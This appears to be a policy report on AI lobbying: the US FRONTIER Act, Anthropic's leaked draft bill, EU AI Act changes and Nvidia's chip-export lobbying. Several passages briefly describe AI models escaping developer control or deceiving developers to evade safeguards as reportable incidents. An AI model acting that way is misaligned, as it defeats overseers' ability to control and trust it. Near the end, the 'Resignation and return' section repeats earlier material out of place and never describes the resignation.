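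The Washington Examiner found that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Its lawyers had an example of why such a framework was needed, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls, which Congress had not designed for the purpose, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model.

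In July, the FRONTIER Act addressed part of that criticism by limiting preemption to new obligations in three areas. It would also let state attorneys general request the developers' reports. The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill did not include CCIA.

Several details of the bill that LegiScan tracks as H.R. 9925 matter more to companies than its main duties. An assessor would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test favors popular products, because their benefits are large and easy to count, while the chance of a catastrophe is a guess. The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, some of those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them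 back in.

Other parts of the bill are stricter than they look. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" don't require anyone to have been hurt. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, so a developer would have had to report it.

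On 19 November Trahan switched to floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. She has not yet published the full text, and much will depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require more frequent audits by less qualified auditors, and a court would have to decide whether that law qualified. The change removes most of what the companies were getting in return for accepting federal audits.

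### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The company had asked for tougher rules for years, so many of its allies expected something stronger than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers'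 models and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

Anthropic's preemption clause would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Laws on child safety and civil rights would survive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that the clause would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

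The critics focused on the court procedure. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He concluded that the draft, which was meant to control dangerous models, would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

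People also worried about the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act the government would license them and could revoke their licences, but under Anthropic's draft they would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. Since state laws would be gone too, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that does AI research.

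Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied publicly. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply and objects to each part. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's already published ideas into legal language at the request of congressional offices. He compared preemption to the federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and said it should be "scalpel-like". He said he took the damage thresholds directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

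Anthropic's proposal compares no worse with rival bills on thresholds, because the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. But those numbers come from California's 2025 law, which predates the summer's incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and almost certainly did less than $1 billion of damage, so a government that wanted to stop the model responsible would have had to prove that something far worse was about to happen.

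Cimino defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse, and compared it to the way officials deal with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that in workplace cases the labour secretary can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He also argued that AI accidents may be irreversible, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and go to court afterwards. Anthropic had reason to fear an executive branch with that power, because the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. But an emergency order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it would have limited abuse without requiring the government to win a trial first.

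Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other point. He called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said Anthropic included the clause because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere, so a company that wants their votes has to offer them something.

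Amodei went further in early December. In a post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates into Chinese, he admitted that the preemption language had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as what looked like a complete bill. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-level access, a waiting period to slow AI systems that improve their successors, and powers to delay unsafe models. He also said federal preemption should mainly set a minimum standard. These positions differ greatly from the October draft and are close to what Trahan had proposed in November.

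The leak may not have been the only time Anthropic's lobbying delayed a safety bill. Newsquawk, citing unnamed sources who had spoken to the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, were close to proposing one in the Senate when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the company wanted stronger or weaker rules, but senators from both parties apparently thought they needed its agreement to proceed.

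The table sets out what the two most active AI developers and CCIA asked for in the main fights.

| Organisation | Bill | Public position | Change it asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | California SB 1047 | Opposed | Leave frontier safety to Washington | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Anthropic | California SB 1047 | Cautiously favourable after amendments | No new state agency, and no lawsuits before harm | Wiener largely agreed, then Newsom vetoed the bill |
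| OpenAI | California SB 53 | Endorsed it eventually | Count federal and international agreements as compliance | Newsom signed it in September 2025 with a limited version of the request |
| Anthropic | California SB 53 | Endorsed | None in its endorsement, though it preferred a federal law | Newsom signed it |
| Anthropic | New York RAISE Act | Criticised the first version, welcomed the final one | Smaller fines | Hochul signed a milder act in December 2025 |
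| CCIA | Connecticut SB 5 | Opposed | A veto | Lamont signed it in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Ten-year moratorium | Opposed | A federal transparency standard instead | The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Its own federal draft | Proposed it privately | Preemption in three areas, and court approval to block a model | The company promised to rewrite the preemption clause |

### Is there really a patchwork?

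The industry's central complaint is that companies will have to obey 50 different sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* describes a future with 50 safety standards, 50 reporting requirements and 50 agencies to report to. It also argues that California, as home to most of the leading developers, could end up writing AI policy for states whose voters had no say in it.

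By CCIA's own count, only about 12% of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law, which makes the problem look smaller. Companies did some lobbying over the rest but don't have to comply with them. Many state AI laws also deal with subjects such as child safety, which the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both leave to the states, so those laws aren't a reason to pass either one.

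The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety so far consists of a few closely similar laws. A developer can publish one safety framework that satisfies both California and New York. The two states' deadlines for reporting an incident differ, but a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Every company these laws cover can afford to employ someone to track the requirements, and OpenAI's own strategy assumes that states can coordinate without Congress.

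The argument for a national standard is stronger when states regulate in detail. If Massachusetts required an evaluation every four months while California accepted a different auditor and schedule, developers would pay for overlapping inspections that added little safety. Small businesses that use AI but don't develop it may have the best complaint. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations and later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and legislators postponed the law before it took effect. An employer with staff in ten states could reasonably fear having to follow ten different laws of this kind.

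In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. The word "savings" is misleading, because $561 billion of that is additional tax revenue, not reduced spending. The revenue also depends on the assumptions that state laws seriously slow AI adoption, that preemption would remove that drag, and that faster adoption would make the economy much more productive.

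The federal government collects about 17 cents in tax for each dollar the economy produces, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output by 2035, or nearly 1% of everything the country is likely to produce over the period. For the revenue figure to be right, state AI laws would have to be costing the economy that much. Requiring a few giant companies to publish safety plans could not plausibly cost that much. Extensive rules on every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI might, but the most serious federal proposals would leave many of those rules in place.

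The estimate also leaves out any benefits of the state laws. If a law prevents an expensive disaster, the money saved should be subtracted from the law's costs. Rules may even speed up adoption in some fields, because a hospital is more likely to buy a product that somebody has checked. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and CCIA has no good evidence for treating them as zero.

State officials say they act because Congress doesn't. Attorneys general argued this against the moratorium, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53. Congress has since produced several drafts but passed no law. State legislators can also correct mistakes faster. Colorado postponed its AI law in one special session, while a mistake in a federal ceiling on state rules could last until both chambers and a president agreed to fix it.

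This is why it has been harder to settle whether a national standard should be a floor or a ceiling than to settle what the rules should be. A floor would protect the public in states that have done nothing, but companies would still face different rules in states that go further. A ceiling would give companies a single set of rules, but AI could soon outgrow them. A ceiling with an expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would give developers a few years of certainty and then force Congress to look again.

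## How have AI companies lobbied in the European Union?

The European Union already has a single AI law, as the industry wants from Congress, but it is much stricter than the industry had in mind. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, so companies there have lobbied over what it requires and when each part begins to apply. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral, have separate and lighter duties.

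The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each write amendments, and the three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Companies can lobby at every stage and in every national capital. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In autumn 2024 OpenAI's staff met Irish officials at a dinner in Galway, and again in October, to promote the company's technology and learn how Ireland would enforce the AI Act, according to The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025).

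### Declared budgets and meetings

Lobbyists in Brussels declare their budgets, often as a range, in the EU's transparency register once a year. The register is voluntary, but senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only lobbyists who have joined it. Those officials and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, which members of the US Congress don't have to do.

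The digital industry declared spending €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, but the companies reported the underlying numbers themselves. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers only companies and associations that declared at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026, excluding some entries that looked implausibly high. The 23 in the technology sector declared €73 million, up 57.8% since 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta's European budget is less than half of what it spends on federal lobbying in the United States. None of these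 sums separates lobbying on AI from lobbying on privacy or competition law.

The register contains many mistakes. After the two groups complained about suspect entries in 2025, its staff corrected or removed declarations worth €47.7 million. About 95% of that was money that organisations had wrongly declared, and the remaining €2.45 million was spending they had left out. The groups worry more about under-reporting, but a total taken from the register could easily be too high.

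Large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, as Marinescu (2025) reported in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. That is about three meetings every working day. AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

### OpenAI's warning and its white paper

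On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He said the draft would be "over-regulating" but he had heard it would "get pulled back", according to Reuters' *OpenAI may leave the EU if regulations bite* (2023). Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed by American companies", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023).

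OpenAI had been lobbying more quietly for a year by then. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published Commission documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a seven-page white paper sent to Commission and Council officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

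In the paper, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The version of the act that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. OpenAI also wanted exemptions for minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or suggesting exam questions for a teacher to check. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that an exemption added later "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

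OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but the documents don't show that its paper was the reason. Google and Microsoft had already asked for the heaviest duties to fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI also sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, whereas TIME judged the company's success by Parliament's text. OpenAI said policymakers had requested the paper.

Altman's request for licensing is also partly consistent with the white paper. He wanted the US government to license the few most capable models, while the EU's high-risk category depended on how people used AI. But a company that tells one legislature it wants strict oversight and tells another that its own precautions are "industry-leading" will seem to prefer oversight that doesn't yet exist.

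### Mistral and the general-purpose models

The European Parliament's June 2023 text of the AI Act put binding duties on the developers of large models. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, wanted the law to regulate applications instead. Its advocates included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who had become an adviser to Mistral and a founding shareholder. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He also sat on the French government's committee on generative AI.

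In November, near the end of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct that developers would write for themselves, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the proposal. A week later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quoted Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying the episode showed that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

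The December 2023 deal made the rules binding. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for dangers and report serious incidents. But Mistral's side got exemptions for many open models and a code of practice that would explain how to comply.

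It is unclear how far O persuaded his former colleagues. The French government wanted a national champion in AI and probably needed little convincing, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, to protect. The three governments had presented their position as a defence of European companies against American ones. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and several members of Parliament felt that Mistral had misled them.

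### The code of practice and the pause letter

Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on successive drafts, and the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In March 2025 the third draft made it optional for developers to assess some dangers to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Lawmakers who had negotiated the act protested, but the final code lists only four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

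The code appeared on 10 July 2025, over two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. Signing seems to have required fairly little change from the others, since several already published safety policies much like the ones the code describes.

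A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the act's high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and its general-purpose rules, due within weeks. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, had set up the group behind the letter. But most signatories were large European companies that buy AI, which made the letter harder to dismiss than "EU needs AI", Meta's campaign of the previous autumn. According to LobbyControl, at least a third of the supporters of Meta's open letter worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

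The Commission replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Mistral signed the code later the same month.

### The Digital Omnibus

In late October 2025 the European Commission was still saying that it was not considering a pause (Euronews, 2025), but on 19 November it proposed one in an omnibus, a single package that changes several laws at once. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025) would amend the AI Act, and a companion proposal would amend data protection law.

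Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with requests from companies and their associations. CCIA and DigitalEurope, an association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both wanted the rules for high-risk systems to start at least 12 months after technical standards were available. The Commission proposed starting them some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

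The report covers only the proposal, which Parliament and the Council then changed. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July. The table compares the main requests with the proposal and the regulation.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and DigitalEurope: start high-risk rules at least 12 months after standards are ready | Start date tied to standards, with a final deadline | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028 |
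| DigitalEurope and Dot Europe: end registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Registration duty deleted | Duty kept, with a shorter form |
| Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow use of sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and models | Allowed | Allowed, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| Meta: pause the whole act | High-risk rules delayed, general-purpose rules left alone | The same |

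The AI Act contains an exemption of the kind OpenAI had argued for in its 2022 white paper. A provider in a high-risk field can decide for itself that its system only assists people and is therefore not high-risk. Registration matters because outsiders learn of these decisions through the public database. The Commission's proposal would have removed the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council restored it.

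They also changed "necessary" to "strictly necessary" in the clause on sensitive data. Google got the wider permission it had asked for, but with tighter conditions. The final law also bans systems that create child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, which was also the deadline for generative systems already on the market to mark their output as AI-made.

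In the clearest case of copying, Microsoft and DigitalEurope asked the Commission to keep information about individual data centres confidential, and the Commission used nearly the same words in its 2024 rules on data centres' energy use, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. Legal experts doubt that the clause is lawful, as Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, and 35 members of Parliament asked the Commission in May to scrap it. Near-identical wording is much better evidence of influence than a shared position, which a government might reach on its own.

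### Lobbying, competitiveness or missing standards?

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Both problems were real. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline by a long way. Standards turn a vague legal duty, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into something an engineer can test. Without them, a maker of recruitment software would have had to guess what the law required.

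But the Commission knew in July 2025 that the standards were late, and it still refused a pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had already described the act as a burden in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June. Political pressure grew after July. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules.

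The companies had good access while the Commission was drafting. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at the Commission's five "reality check" workshops, including 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term. Part of that rise must be because those parties won more seats and because Parliament has required all its members to publish such meetings only since late 2023.

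The rules on general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI, Google and Meta directly, stayed on schedule, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers under them in August 2026. The postponed rules mostly affect companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending, medicine and similar purposes, where the standards were missing. The largest AI developers would have most wanted the general-purpose rules delayed, which suggests that Meta and its allies did not control the outcome.

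Some delay was probably coming even without lobbying, because the Commission could hardly enforce requirements that nobody knew how to meet. Lobbying and governments' worries about growth better explain the changes that had nothing to do with standards. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI and need only "take measures to support" that understanding. But those worries can't be fully separated from lobbying, since ministers hear about competitiveness mainly from companies.

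The delay also has a lasting effect not mentioned in its official justification. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities use it. The 16-month delay therefore lets hiring and credit software released during that time stay outside the rules, possibly for years.

Industry thinks the Omnibus changes are too slow, while digital rights groups think they go too far, as Stan (2026) found in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who believes that the act overregulates high-risk AI, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). Meta told the Irish government, which holds the Council's rotating presidency until the end of December, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and that Europe's digital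 rulebook needs a complete overhaul.

### The data half

The companion proposal on data protection is still under negotiation, and it may matter more to AI developers than the delay. The Commission wants to confirm in law that a company may train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require people's consent. People could still opt out. CCIA and DigitalEurope had both asked for this change. Regulators had already accepted the idea in some circumstances, but only in a non-binding opinion.

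Some changes in the data proposal came from outside the technology industry. Google wanted firms to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting firms refuse when people abuse their right to make such requests, as the German government had urged. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the looser rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers.

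National governments agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that would make more personal data available for AI training, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*. Negotiators in Parliament paused their talks because of a split inside the European People's Party, the largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The federation has also publicised an appeal from business to member states to stop the package and return to the Commission's original proposal.

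## What did Jensen Huang's personal lobbying change on chip exports?

In 2025 President Trump twice let Nvidia sell chips to China that US rules had blocked, each time within a week of meeting Jensen Huang at the White House. It is hard to know whether the meetings caused the decisions.

### The controls and Nvidia's objection

Since October 2022, the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refuses one. The aim is to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese military from getting enough computing power to build frontier models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the performance limits and has tightened them several times, "in fits and starts" according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just under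 the limits, the last of which was the H20. It objects to the controls mainly because of the revenue it loses. China and Hong Kong supplied about $17 billion of its revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13%, and Huang has said the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

### What followed the meetings

The list below leaves out most of the two men's phone calls, which neither has dated.

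| Huang's contact with Trump | What the government did next |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025, White House | Nothing on chips for ten weeks |
| Early April 2025, dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 13 May 2025, Riyadh, during Trump's Gulf tour | Dropped President Biden's worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, the same day |
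| 10 July 2025, White House | Promised by 14 July to license the H20 |
| 6 August 2025, White House | Began issuing H20 licences two days later |
| 19 November 2025, US–Saudi investment forum | Approved advanced chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the same day |
| 3 December 2025, White House | Announced on 8 December that China could buy the H200 |
| 29 September 2026, White House lunch, where Huang signed the AI accord | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, on 16 November |

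Huang's April 2025 dinner at Mar-a-Lago did not spare Nvidia's H20 chip from export controls. He has since told senators that he attended the $1 million dinner, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). NPR reported on 9 April 2025 that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. That same day, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

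Huang's lobbying was more successful in the summer. After the July meeting, the administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. BIS issued no licences for several weeks, then began issuing them after Huang returned to the White House.

The August licences came with a charge of 15% of the revenue from the sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. This is the clearest sign that Huang changed something himself. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, so the five-point reduction would have saved it $100 million to $250 million. It sold only about $50 million, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. The charge was also legally doubtful,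 since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It scores about 15,800 on BIS's scale of processing performance, compared with about 2,400 for the H20. Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the government got 25%. This time officials found a neater way to collect the money. The chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, would pass through the United States for testing, and officials would charge a 25% import tariff when they arrived. In January 2026 BIS published the conditions, which included a cap on Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers. Sales were slow to start, but *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration later approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

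Trump refused Huang an even larger concession, the sale to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all advised him against selling it, according to the Wall Street Journal. Trump didn't raise it with Xi, even though Huang had as much access to him that month as at any other time.

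### Bills that Nvidia opposed

Huang had a harder time persuading Congress. The Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill included the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of Nvidia chips, supported the act. Huang argued that it would harm the United States more than the Diffusion Rule.

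On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump and also met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Senator John Kennedy skipped the committee meeting, saying Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice about selling technology to China. Congressional leaders left the act out of the final bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes a lobbying effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. The White House's support probably mattered more than the meeting with senators, because leaders of the president's own party rarely add a clause he opposes to a bill he has to sign.

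Nvidia also faced three other bills in Congress in 2026:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track chips so that buyers could not divert them.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so it matters more to the Dutch manufacturer ASML than to Nvidia.

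Lawmakers moved all three into this year's defence bill in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Nvidia and its rival AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the unusual request that Trump confirm Huang would not be at the negotiating table when Trump met Xi.

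### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that AI developers build on whatever chips they can buy. Most write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will learn to use chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which will then have the money to improve them and sell them around the world. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while they were in place.

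Security officials reply that Nvidia's chips help Chinese laboratories now, while the promised dependence may never come. Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser in his first term, and 19 other former officials and experts asked Lutnick in July 2025 to reverse the H20 decision. They said the chip ran finished models very well, though it was poor at training them.

Huang's case depends on whether Nvidia's sales in China reduce Huawei's. They would if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. Huang's case is better over a longer period, because strong demand persuades investors to pay for new factories.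 But Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers before the controls began, and when Washington allowed the H20, Beijing told companies to avoid it. Beijing was evidently worried about becoming dependent on Nvidia's chips, which supports Huang's theory but also gives reason to doubt that he could make it work.

Anthropic has been the most outspoken opponent of chip sales to China among AI developers. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the remark risked offending a major investor. But export controls also protect Anthropic's sales by holding back its Chinese competitors, just as looser controls would increase Nvidia's sales.

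Anthropic and Nvidia had already argued about smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In Taipei a few weeks later, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

### Resignation and return

Also in May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Huang may not have known about the request when he spoke in Taipei, but within weeks his company had strong reason to doubt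 the claim.

Huang's lobbying preceded two relaxations of US chip export controls, though its effect is hard to separate from other pressures. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Huang met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade negotiations with China over rare earths. In December, after further lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

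Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on an earnings call the following week that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump said publicly that it should, and called the loss of Huang the real threat. Late on Sunday 22 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. They announced the decision the next day, saying senior officials had given them confidence that his return posed no national security risk.

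Trump claimed credit for Huang's return within hours. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) quotes him as saying he had spoken to directors "directly and indirectly" and convinced them. Semafor reported that he had dialled into the board meeting, according to *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), but Trump said only that he was "represented" there. He did not have to persuade every director. Some already wanted Huang back, and the board had lost a leading candidate to replace him, Rene Haas, who signed a new contract at the chip designer Arm. But the board cited the government's assurance on security as a reason for its vote, and no investor or director could have given that assurance.

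Trump also said that a "very thorough investigation" had exonerated Huang. ABC News asked the White House which investigation he meant. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed.

Trump may have had motives besides friendship. Nvidia's shares had fallen after the resignation, and Trump agreed that this was "probably" part of his reason. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The shares rose 34% on the day Huang returned, which would have added roughly $4 million to $20 million to a holding of that size. The White House says outside advisers manage the investments without direction from Trump, and his disclosures contain no evidence that he ordered the trades. Either way, a president worried about the stock market had reason to help Huang, regardless of what Huang said to him over dinner.

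### The hearing of 3 December

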